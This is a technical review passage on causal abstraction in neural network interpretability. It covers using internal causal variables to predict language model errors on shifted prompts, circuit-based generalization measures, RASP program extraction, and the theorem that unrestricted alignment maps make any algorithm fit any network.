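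Varied behavioural testing is the more serious rival. A tester who changes only one symbol in a problem is intervening, not just observing a correlation, and Joshi and colleagues place changes to a prompt on the same rung as changes to activations. One problem with a new symbol, (A, A, E, E), exposes the table system, which tens of thousands of interchange interventions on the old symbols did not. If a model solves equality problems with letters, faces, arrows, sounds and numbers, that rules out most hypotheses that tie its success to one kind of object. Scientists relied on varied conditions in this way long before anyone could examine the inside of the systems they studied.

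Behavioural testing can miss failures because the tester must choose what to vary. The hand-built network answers correctly on all 1.6 billion problems made of whole numbers from 0 to 199, because no gap in that range is more than 199 times another. A tester who stayed within that range would have no reason to expect the failure on (200, 0, 1, 0), and the weights show exactly where to look for it. However, trying some very large numbers is an obvious precaution that would also have found the problem, and nobody can read such limits from the weights of a large language model. Knowing a mechanism therefore has to give better predictions in practice than behavioural evidence does for similar effort. Geiger and colleagues point to early evidence that it can, from experiments in which Huang and colleagues used internal causal variables to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

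## Does finding the mechanism improve predictions on unfamiliar inputs?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test so far in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took tasks for which researchers had already found causal variables in language models, altered the prompts so that the model made more mistakes, and tried to predict which of its answers were wrong. Predictors that used the causal variables usually beat predictors that used the model's confidence or other activations.

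The main experiments tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on five tasks. In the name task, a sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to give the other. In the price task, which comes from the Alpaca experiments, the model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. The other tasks are naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Researchers understand the mechanisms for the name and price tasks fairly well. For the other three, the high-level model has one intermediate variable, such as the country or the position of the chosen option, and doesn't describe how the network computes it.

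Each task had two altered versions, for ten shifted settings in total. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task rather than the model's training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. They changed details that should not matter to a system with a general solution, such as the currency symbol or the wording of the request, and picked changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

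### Scoring the predictions

Every method in the comparison gives each answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. AUC-ROC measures how well these scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Half the answers in each test set were right and half were wrong.

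One rival method used the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Huang and colleagues tried four versions, which differed in which words they counted and in the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The other rival was a linear probe trained on activations from right and wrong answers. Researchers often place such a probe at the last word of the prompt without knowing whether the model uses the activations there to solve the task.

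### Counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model answered a new prompt using the causal variable that produces correct answers on familiar prompts. It reuses the interchange intervention, with the new prompt as the source.

In the price task the high-level model has two intermediate variables. One records whether the price is above the lower bound and the other whether it is below the upper bound, and the answer is yes if both checks pass. Suppose the new prompt asks whether an item costing £12 lies between £4 and £9. The procedure for the upper-bound check is as follows:

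1. On dollar prompts that the model answers correctly, use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the subspace that holds the result of the check. In Llama it was in layers 11 and 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.
2. Run the model on the £12 prompt and record the activations in that subspace.
3. Choose a familiar prompt with a known right answer, such as whether $5 lies between $3 and $8. Both checks pass, and the model says yes.
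4. Run the familiar prompt again with the recorded activations copied in. If they hold "above the upper bound", the answer should change to no.
5. Repeat with many familiar prompts and count how often the answer is the one the algorithm predicts.

The same procedure applies to the lower-bound check, in layers 8 to 10. For $k$ familiar prompts, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer after the copy into prompt } i = \text{predicted answer}\big].$$

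Averaging over many familiar prompts matters because the answer $Y$ also depends on the rest of the network's state, the background $B$. If a variable $V$ determines $Y$ for only one background, that relationship can fail when the background changes. The average estimates $P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B[P(Y \mid V, B)]$, the effect of $V$ across backgrounds.

When there is only one variable, the predicted answer can be the model's own answer to the new prompt, so no answer key is needed. If the model says that a city is in Peru, one can copy the "country" subspace from that prompt into prompts about other cities and check whether the model now answers "Peru" for those too. If it doesn't, something other than the usual variable probably produced the original answer. This is harder in the price task because a "no" does not show which check failed, and Huang and colleagues observed that the model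 may skip the upper-bound check once the lower-bound check has failed.

This also suggests that the method should have trouble catching errors that come from false facts the model has learned. If the model has learned the wrong country for a city, the usual variable may carry the wrong value as firmly as it would the right one. The copied activations would then reproduce the mistake, and the score would be high. The AUC-ROC of 0.92 on familiar city prompts suggests this was not typical, perhaps because the model represents wrong facts less distinctly.

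### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation takes a lot of compute because every new prompt requires many further runs. Value probing takes less because it uses only the activations in the variable's subspace. A researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, for example whether the price is below the upper bound. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. If it assigns 97% to "above the bound" and 3% to "below", the score is 0.97. A split of 55% and 45% gives a score of 0.55, which suggests that the model does not clearly represent either value.

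The classifier's training labels are values of the variable, so training it doesn't require examples of wrong answers. The classifier is meant to be uncertain about activations that are near the boundary between two values or far from all familiar activations. This is doubtful for the distant activations if the classifier is linear, because its confidence can grow with distance from the boundary even where it has no data. Value probing was competitive in some experimental settings and poor in others. It reached 0.777 with the new currency symbol but only 0.611 on the name task with Chinese names.

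### Results on the shifted prompts

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC-ROC in eight of the ten shifted settings and improved on the earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. The table shows seven of the ten settings. Its confidence column gives the best of the four versions in each setting, which favours confidence because nobody would know in advance which version would do best.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last word of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
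|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: £ in place of $ | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples all from one country | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
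| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The currency result shows that a predictor can do very well on the original prompts but much worse when the prompts change. On dollar prices, the probe at the last word scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. With the £ sign, the probe dropped to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned signs of error specific to the original prompts.

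Confidence was clearly better for the longer Harry Potter passages. It was about as good for city prompts in another language and for the reworded Harry Potter request, where the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. It also scored higher on familiar exam questions (0.810 against 0.785). Those questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so the known variable covers only the last step of answering them.

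An appendix to the paper shows that knowing the variable helped a good deal, but only when the shift was large. The prompt contained two worked examples about cities in one country, which misled the model more for some countries than for others. With Vietnamese cities, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence did as well as counterfactual simulation (0.933 and 0.932). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored at most 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. (The table's fourth row gives these same two scores, but the paper's main results list the accuracy as 78%.)

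### Is it the causal variable that helps?

Counterfactual simulation differs from the rival methods in several ways, so its success doesn't prove that causal variables are better predictors than other activations. A cleaner comparison uses the same kind of probe, trained on the same labels, and changes only the activations it reads. In all six shifted settings for prices, names and cities, a probe on the causal variable scored higher than a probe at the last word of the prompt, with averages of 0.81 and 0.70.

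Reworded name prompts are the one exception when the comparison is with the background, meaning the activations that remain after removing the causal variable's subspace. On these prompts, a probe on the background scored 0.749 and a probe on the causal variable scored 0.665. The other two tasks, exam questions and Harry Potter, provide little evidence on this point. Their causal variable is located at the last word of the prompt, so the two probes read nearly the same activations and their scores are almost identical.

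Huang and colleagues also compared AUC-ROC with IIA, varying the location and size of the subspace. On familiar prompts, alignments with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions of correctness, as one would expect if both depend on finding the variable the model uses. But the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1, and some early-layer representations with a high IIA still predicted poorly.

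Their explanation is that the model computes some variables easily even when it answers incorrectly. For example, copying "12" into a question about whether an item's price is between $3 and $8 should change the answer to no, and if it does so reliably, the price variable has a high IIA. But the model may read the price correctly and then make a mistake in the comparison. The price variable would then look the same in successful and failed runs, so it could not distinguish them. A useful variable has to control the answer and come late enough in the computation to reflect the error.

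Huang and colleagues suggest that when two representations have a similar IIA, the one with the higher AUC-ROC is preferable. They selected layers this way, using separate familiar prompts. Half of the answers in those prompts were wrong, which weakens counterfactual simulation's advertised advantage of needing no wrong answers for training.

### Detecting errors and forecasting them

The least supported premise in the earlier argument from abstraction was that the network computes the same variables on new inputs. Counterfactual simulation tests that premise one input at a time, but it requires running the model on each new prompt. Before running the model on a prompt with a £ sign, nobody could have used the method to predict that accuracy would drop from 96% to 91%. The results therefore support using a mechanism to detect failures, but not to forecast them.

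Detection is still useful when the right answer is hard to obtain. In the price and name tasks, the right answer is easy to obtain because the high-level model computes it, and a short program could check every output. Those tasks are best seen as tests of the principle. The city and exam tasks are closer to a real use, since the "country" variable contains no geography and the "position" variable contains no law or algebra.

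The method predicts whether the model's answer will be right, but not which wrong answer it might give. Huang and colleagues excluded the outputs that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, which were less than 10% of the total. In all the shifts they tested, the task stayed the same and the instructions remained clear, so the results may not apply to changes that make the model misunderstand the task or attempt a different one.

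The balanced test sets also make the scores look more useful than they might be in practice. With longer Harry Potter passages, the model complied 96% of the time, so 1,000 responses would include about 40 failures. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of good responses. On a balanced set, 80% of its alarms would be real. On those 1,000 responses, it would flag 32 failures and 192 good responses, so only about 14% of its alarms would be real. A user must also choose the score at which to raise the alarm, and AUC-ROC doesn't show whether a threshold set on familiar prompts will suit new ones.

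All the shifted tests used one 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. On familiar city prompts, counterfactual simulation also worked on a 13-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.877 against 0.649 for confidence. It was not run on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required. There seems to be no independent replication yet. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that DAS assumes variables lie in linear subspaces and that somebody has to propose the high-level model. They argue that a partial high-level model is often enough, and the city results support this.

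Some internal warning signs can be measured without a high-level model. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses sparse autoencoders and finds that unusual prompts, including ones with small typos and attempts to bypass safety training, activate more spurious concepts inside language models. This measures how unfamiliar a prompt is to the model, but it does not yet predict error, because models often answer unfamiliar prompts correctly.

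*Circuit Condensation* (2026) comes closer to predicting errors. It further trains a model so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, then measures how much higher the circuit alone scores the right answer than a wrong one. This margin separated the original model's errors from its correct answers with a median AUC-ROC of 0.894, against 0.645 for an equally small circuit found without the extra training. But the original model's own margin would separate them perfectly, because it defines what counts as an error. The result is evidence that the small circuit reproduces the model's successes and failures, but it doesn't show that the circuit can predict them without an answer key.

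### Forecasts from familiar inputs alone

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined models only on familiar inputs and tried to predict which rule each would follow on new ones. Their results cast some doubt on the view that such predictions depend on causal evidence.

In one study, 270 small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit every training label. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The string ")(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, and training included no strings of this kind. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed widely on 1,000 strings for which the rules give different answers.

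Li and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier positions a transformer draws information from. In some models, certain heads distinguished positions where the string so far had more closing brackets than opening ones, which is exactly the information needed to apply the nesting rule. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new ones. Knowing whether a model had such a head improved the prediction even after accounting for the model's size and training settings.

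They then replaced every head's attention with uniform attention, which draws equally on all earlier positions. Models with one type of these heads became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but models with another type became better. The second type of head predicted the nesting rule just as well as the first, even though the attention patterns in those models apparently hindered its use. This result is a counterexample to Huang and colleagues' claim that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour, at least when comparing many models trained on the same task.

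The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average. Across models, its effects on familiar and new strings correlated at only 0.24. An experimenter who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. They therefore consider it weak evidence against a proposed mechanism when an intervention has little effect on familiar data.

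These experiments do not test causal abstraction directly. Li and colleagues removed all the attention patterns at once instead of copying a variable's value between inputs, so they could not isolate the effect of one head. They also did not measure how well a high-level model predicts the outcome of interventions. A positive result from interchange interventions might generalize to unfamiliar inputs better than the lack of an effect did here, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

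The bracket models also include a real example of a pathway that stays hidden on familiar inputs. Some one-layer models judged the new strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. This shortcut would have misclassified half of the invalid familiar strings, but those models were over 99% accurate on familiar strings. Li and colleagues believe the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. It appeared only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights.

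### Circuits as predictors in vision models

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma et al., 2026) uses circuits to predict how well vision transformers, which classify images, will perform on new kinds of images. Each circuit is a list of estimates of how much every connection in the network contributes to its output, and isn't matched to an algorithm. The paper derives two measures from these circuits, and neither requires labels for the new images. Dependency Depth Bias compares the contributions of deep and shallow layers, and helps users choose among models before deployment. The Circuit Shift Score measures how much a model's circuit changes between familiar and new images, and helps users monitor the model after deployment. On average, the measures correlated with actual performance more strongly than existing measures did, by 13.4 percentage points before deployment and 34.1 after.

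Using a model's mechanism to predict its performance before deployment helps more on some datasets than on others. On PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a researcher trains each model on one style and tests it on another, which gives twelve combinations. In the supplement to *Inside-Out*, the best version of Dependency Depth Bias had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on the new style, compared with 0.88 for accuracy on the familiar style, which takes very little computation to measure. The advantage was larger for wildlife photographs from four locations, at 0.84 against 0.71. The measure also depends on the chosen boundary between shallow and deep layers. For one version, moving that boundary changed the average rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.63, and finding the best position required the results on the new images. Extracting a circuit took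 about thirteen times as long as running the model normally.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) is a later test of both measures by a second group. On PACS, it found rank correlations of 0.89 for Dependency Depth Bias and 0.98 for the Circuit Shift Score. On DomainNet, which has 345 object classes instead of seven, these fell to 0.63 and 0.70. The correlation for accuracy on familiar images was 0.62 on DomainNet, so Dependency Depth Bias had lost most of its advantage over accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the circuit measures appear to cover only the vision transformers among the 48 models in the study.

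Banerjee and colleagues propose a different measure, which performed better on DomainNet (a correlation of 0.79, and 0.88 on PACS). They extract a separate circuit for each class, such as "dog" or "guitar", in each style of training image. A model scores well if its dog circuit stays similar across styles and remains different from its guitar circuit. The measure requires no images from the new style, so it can forecast accuracy before any are available. It does require several training styles, because with only one the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52. They prove that the ranking of models becomes correct as the number of styles grows, but the proof assumes that models with better accuracy on new styles have higher scores. That assumption is the claim in question, and their support for it is experimental. They also warn that a high score does not guarantee that any individual prediction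 is correct.

Two related proposals measure how consistently a network computes. Sun's *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* measures the extent to which a language model applies the same circuit across different inputs, and links this to generalization in three case studies. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* studies new combinations of familiar parts. It uses activation patching to measure how consistently internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. If this index is at least $\mathcal{M}_0$ on the training data, then the extra error on new combinations is at most of order $1 - \mathcal{M}_0$, plus statistical terms. Higher consistency therefore gives a smaller bound, but the bound leaves out a constant that determines whether it is informative for a given network.

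### Programs behind generalization to longer inputs

Much of this work predicts success from internal structure without identifying what the network computes. Research on RASP, a family of programming languages whose programs can represent a transformer's computations, connects success on new inputs to specific algorithms. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced a variant called RASP-L and used it to predict which tasks transformers will generalize on to inputs longer than any in training. The conjecture is roughly that transformers generalize this way when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. This conjecture agreed with experiments on a range of algorithmic tasks, and it led to ways of presenting addition and parity that let transformers trained from scratch handle much longer inputs.

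That conjecture is about tasks and leaves open whether a network that generalizes is running anything like the program. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* looks in trained transformers for the intermediate quantities that a RASP-L program computes. For several algorithms, a linear probe could read these quantities from the activations, and interventions showed that the subspaces the probes had found were crucial for high accuracy. The networks therefore use this information, but this is weaker evidence than a high IIA, which would require the output to change to the particular value that the program predicts.

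In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite the whole trained network as a long, equivalent RASP program, then use causal interventions to find a small part that is sufficient for the behaviour. This method does not require them to propose a program first. For small transformers that generalized to longer inputs, it often produced a short, readable program.

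Both projects start with networks that generalize and find algorithms inside them, so they explain success after the fact. To test whether finding an algorithm predicts success, one would extract programs from networks before testing any of them on longer inputs, and include networks that turn out to fail. If simple programs were equally common in the networks that succeed and those that fail, finding one would be no reason to expect success. An extracted program does at least give a definite prediction for every input length, which a correctness score or a measure of circuit similarity cannot.

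## Could any algorithm be matched to any network?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system implements almost any computation, because one can always pair the system's successive states with those of the computation. David Chalmers replied that each component of the computation must correspond to its own part of the system, and that these parts must causally affect one another as the components do. Geiger and colleagues recount this debate in their paper on computational explanation and use causal abstraction to make Chalmers's requirement precise.

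*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as the network meets a few fairly mild conditions. Without limits on the map, even a perfect IIA would not show which algorithm the network uses.

### The theorem and its proof

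The theorem is about interchange interventions and has five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
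5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption. When they ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, no two produced the same activations. The hand-built equality network from the first section violates the assumption because its first layer gives zeros for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, where some words may never be the model's top choice, but this seems to be rare.

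The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. In outline, it does the following at each layer that holds a variable:

1. Give every activation vector that can arise before an intervention at this layer a new code, chosen so that each single coordinate of the code identifies the whole vector. There are more real numbers than items on any list, so such a code always exists.
2. Assign one coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables at this layer. The coordinate identifies everything the layer contains, so one can work out the variable's value from it, whatever the variable is.
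3. An interchange intervention now combines coordinates from different runs. The result is usually a mixed code that no ordinary run produces, so the map is still free to translate it into any unused activation vector.
4. Translate each mixed code into a vector that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such vectors exist, and there are enough of them to give every mixed code its own.

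For example, the base in the equality task might be (A, A, B, C) and the source (A, B, C, D). If the proposed variable is "the first two objects are the same", copying its value from the source sets it to false. The base's second pair also differs, so the algorithm predicts "yes". The mixed code identifies both inputs, and the map translates it into an activation vector that makes the network answer "yes". If the proposed variable is instead the identity of the first object, copying it changes nothing, because that object is A in both inputs. The algorithm then predicts "no", and a different map translates the mixed code into a vector that makes the network answer "no". Both algorithms get a perfect score on the same network. In both cases the comparison is computed in the map, and the network only turns the resulting vector into an answer.

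An unrestricted abstraction therefore cannot support projection to new problems. Suppose a network that meets the other conditions solves all 256 equality problems made from the symbols A to D. Every algorithm that solves those problems is then an abstraction of the network on them. Some of these algorithms disagree about problems with the new symbols E and F, so we would have no more reason to trust one algorithm's predictions than another's. Extending the map to E and F would not help, because we would first need to know the network's activations on the new problems and which activations produce which answers. With that information, we could already work out the network's answers without the algorithm.

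Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on unseen inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how serious the problem is in practice.

### Experiments with flexible maps

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map assigns whole units to variables, the linear map is a rotation like those DAS learns, and the non-linear map is an invertible neural network. They trained a small network with three hidden layers to over 99% accuracy on hierarchical equality, then scored each map on interventions they had not used to fit it.

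The identity map generally did worst. For the algorithm with both equality variables, the linear map did well in the early layers, but its IIA fell substantially in the third layer. This pattern would normally suggest where the network stores the two variables. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where they were stored.

For the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps. The theorem suggests that a suitable map exists, and further tests indicated that the non-linear map was too small to express it. When fitted to 1,000 interventions, the non-linear map scored over 99% on them, presumably by memorizing them, but when fitted to 1.28 million, it scored no more than 55% on them. A low IIA can therefore reflect a limit of the map instead of a fact about the network.

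The non-linear map also reached a high IIA on networks that could not do the task. On an untrained equality network with random weights, the most complex map scored above 80%. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the network solves the task. A high IIA is still possible because IIA counts only runs with an intervention, and in those runs the map can do the part of the task that the network cannot.

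The second task was the name task from the previous section, which researchers call indirect object identification. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the 31 million and 70 million parameter models never did.

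With the non-linear map, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialized models of all four sizes. The map also aligned the algorithm with the two small models after training, though less accurately than before. This may be because the activations of small models become more alike late in training, which makes information harder for the map to extract. A model's IIA can therefore fall during training even though the model never had the algorithm.

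In the 410-million-parameter model, the results depended on the complexity of the map. The model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the random starting point. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end. Results were similar for most retrained copies of the model, but in one copy that had learned the task, even a complex map did not produce an alignment.

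A third experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task has six objects in three pairs, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair also matches. One algorithm, And-Or, stores whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does. The other, And-Or-And, stores whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use each algorithm by training them on interventions as well as ordinary inputs. In the layer trained to hold the variables, the right algorithm got a perfect score with the linear map, while the wrong one got about 0.75 or 0.65. With the non-linear map, the difference almost disappeared. This is the best evidence that a restricted map can identify the right algorithm, though the training had placed the variables in separate groups of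 units, where they would be easy to find with a linear map.

### Restricting the map

The linear representation hypothesis says that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. If this is true of the variables under study, linear alignment maps are enough to find them. Restricting alignments to linear maps also avoids the theorem, because a rotation has far too few free parameters to encode a table of answers. Specifying a rotation takes 120 numbers in a layer of 16 units, like those of the equality network, but about half a million in a layer of 1,000 units, which may be part of the reason DAS can find alignments in very wide random networks.

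Geiger and colleagues report that researchers have used linear maps to locate variables in language models for arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and many other tasks, and they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Some features have more complicated shapes. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a two-dimensional linear subspace can still contain a circle. A clearer exception is a set of small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, so symbols at different positions could share the same line.

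Researchers who allow only linear maps may wrongly conclude that an algorithm is absent. On the six-object task, the linear score for And-Or-And rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while the non-linear score stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have started with a simple encoding and later changed to a non-linear one. But the linear score could also have fallen because the network abandoned the algorithm, and the non-linear score might have stayed high either way, which is the dilemma in their title. Linear maps can also lead researchers to wrongly conclude that an algorithm is present, by finding subspaces that the network does not normally use.

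Another safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network and compare the scores. A high score on the untrained network shows that the map, rather than the network, is doing the computation. But if the untrained network scores 100%, no trained network can score higher. Comparing IIA with the network's task accuracy reveals networks that cannot do the task, but not networks that solve it with a different algorithm, which is usually the case of interest.

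One could also allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. For the 410-million-parameter model, a plot of IIA against map complexity would separate the trained model from the random one, even though the eight-layer map scores about the same on both. But it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who use probes had the same debate about how powerful a probe should be, and proposed several measures without settling it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case because the linear score tracks the model's performance, but admit that they cannot justify this formally.

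### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that works only by memorizing should fail on new inputs. In the main experiment on the name task, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the sentences used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names for fitting and testing. The non-linear map still aligned perfectly with the trained network but now failed on the random one, a difference the main experiment had not shown. The linear map also scored fairly well on the trained network.

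This test does not always work. In the equality task the objects are random vectors, so the test problems contained objects that the map had not been trained on, and it still scored above 80% on a random network. The map had probably learned to compare vectors itself. A random network passes on nearly all the information in its input, and a flexible map can learn a general rule from that information. Success on new inputs shows that the map and the network together generalize, so a researcher still needs a random-network control to judge how much the network contributes.

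Requiring success on new inputs also seems to bring back the extrapolator's circle, since we would have to study those inputs before we could predict anything about them.

We can avoid the circle by testing the map on different inputs from the ones we want to predict. We can fit the map on some names, freeze it, test it on a second set of names, and then predict the model's behaviour on a third. The step from the second set to the third is still induction, and it can fail if the third set differs in a relevant way. But the test provides evidence that a record of correct answers does not, because a model can answer correctly for new names while the map fails on them. That failure would be evidence that the map had not found the variable the model uses.

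Huang and colleagues' error predictions for prices with a pound sign were a non-circular test because the subspace was fitted only on dollar prices, which did not guarantee that the predictions would succeed. Successful predictions of this kind can give us reason to trust an abstraction, as they can for any other scientific hypothesis. Until an abstraction has passed such a test, a high IIA supports projection only to the extent that we have independent reasons to trust the kind of map that produced it.

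### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep a permissive definition of implementation. In their view, a causal explanation should let us control a system and predict what would happen if things were different. Even a contrived map does this for a fixed set of inputs. It specifies which change to the activations will have the effect the algorithm predicts, and it lets an experimenter change one variable while leaving the others alone.

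They compare the theorem to results about regulators and agents, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to these results, a system that behaves successfully must have a certain internal structure, but the results don't specify how the system represents anything. On this reading, the theorem is constructive because its proof gives a method, at least in principle, for controlling a network in the terms of any suitable algorithm.

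Geiger and colleagues deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. For prediction, they also require a native encoding, and they expect the right restriction on maps to vary between brains and artificial networks and between tasks. This answers the philosophical objection, but they thereby concede that implementation alone, in their sense, gives no reason to expect the network to match the algorithm's answers on new inputs.

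They are also somewhat reassured that the contrived maps were hard to find, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but the same kind of network learned nearly perfect maps for the other equality algorithms and for the name task, including maps for language models with random weights. The difficulty of learning contrived maps therefore does not reliably rule them out.

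### Several algorithms for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the related problem of non-identifiability, where the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. Its experiments showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of a network.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose one algorithm stores whether each pair matches, and another stores only whether the first pair matches and does everything else in one step. The two are compatible because the second just leaves out a variable. A network that implements the first will also implement the second, and both algorithms predict the same answers.

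And-Or and And-Or-And also agree on every correct answer, but they are real rivals because they lead us to expect different errors. And-Or stores the comparison of the middle pair once, so a mistake there affects every problem that depends on it. And-Or-And uses the comparison in two variables, so a network could get it right for one and wrong for the other. Anyone who wants to predict the network's failures therefore needs to choose between the two algorithms, though someone who only wants to know whether it will succeed on new problems may not.

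When an algorithm can be matched to several subspaces, a researcher who wants to monitor a variable has to decide which subspace to watch. Huang and colleagues found that representations with similar IIA can differ in how well they predict errors, so IIA alone may not be enough to choose between them.

### Checks against systems with known structure

Nobody knows the true algorithm of a large language model, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation that scores well is correct. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, avoided this problem by using ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations. These included a gas, a population of predators and prey, a microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a program that ranks numbers. For each system, they wrote the correct alignment by hand and made deliberately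 wrong explanations. They tested whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish the right explanations from the wrong ones.

Causal metrics did best overall. Measures of how well an explanation reproduces ordinary outputs, or of whether a probe can read its variables, were unreliable. But IIA detected the fault in only two of six further tests, which were built around subtle faults such as a variable that affects the output but is missing from the explanation. One reason is that IIA checks only the final output, so the intermediate variables can be wrong without lowering the score. These faults were chosen to be hard to detect, so the two-thirds miss rate may not hold for wrong explanations in practice.

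Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, Causal Abstraction Error, which detected all six faults. It averages the difference between the values the explanation predicts and the values the system actually takes over a sample of interventions. Some of those interventions disturb parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Without them, the metric missed two of the faults. Such interventions help test the earlier premise that no other pathway dominates the output.

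For most of the systems examined, 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation almost every time. But if an explanation is wrong on only 1% of interventions, a researcher needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding an error. The size of the network makes little difference to this number.

The new metric does not solve the triviality problem either. It evaluates an explanation together with a given alignment map, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could make the map complicated enough for the explanation to pass. They reduce this risk by requiring a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable and by intervening on several variables at once. The problem doesn't arise in the benchmark because the correct maps were written by hand.

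Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, offer a more principled way to restrict maps. They start from an abstraction that already holds, in which each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. They prove that this abstraction survives any reversible change within a block, however non-linear, and any reordering of the coordinates, as long as one tracks where each block goes. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one abstraction that someone could have built on those blocks, although a particular abstraction may survive it.

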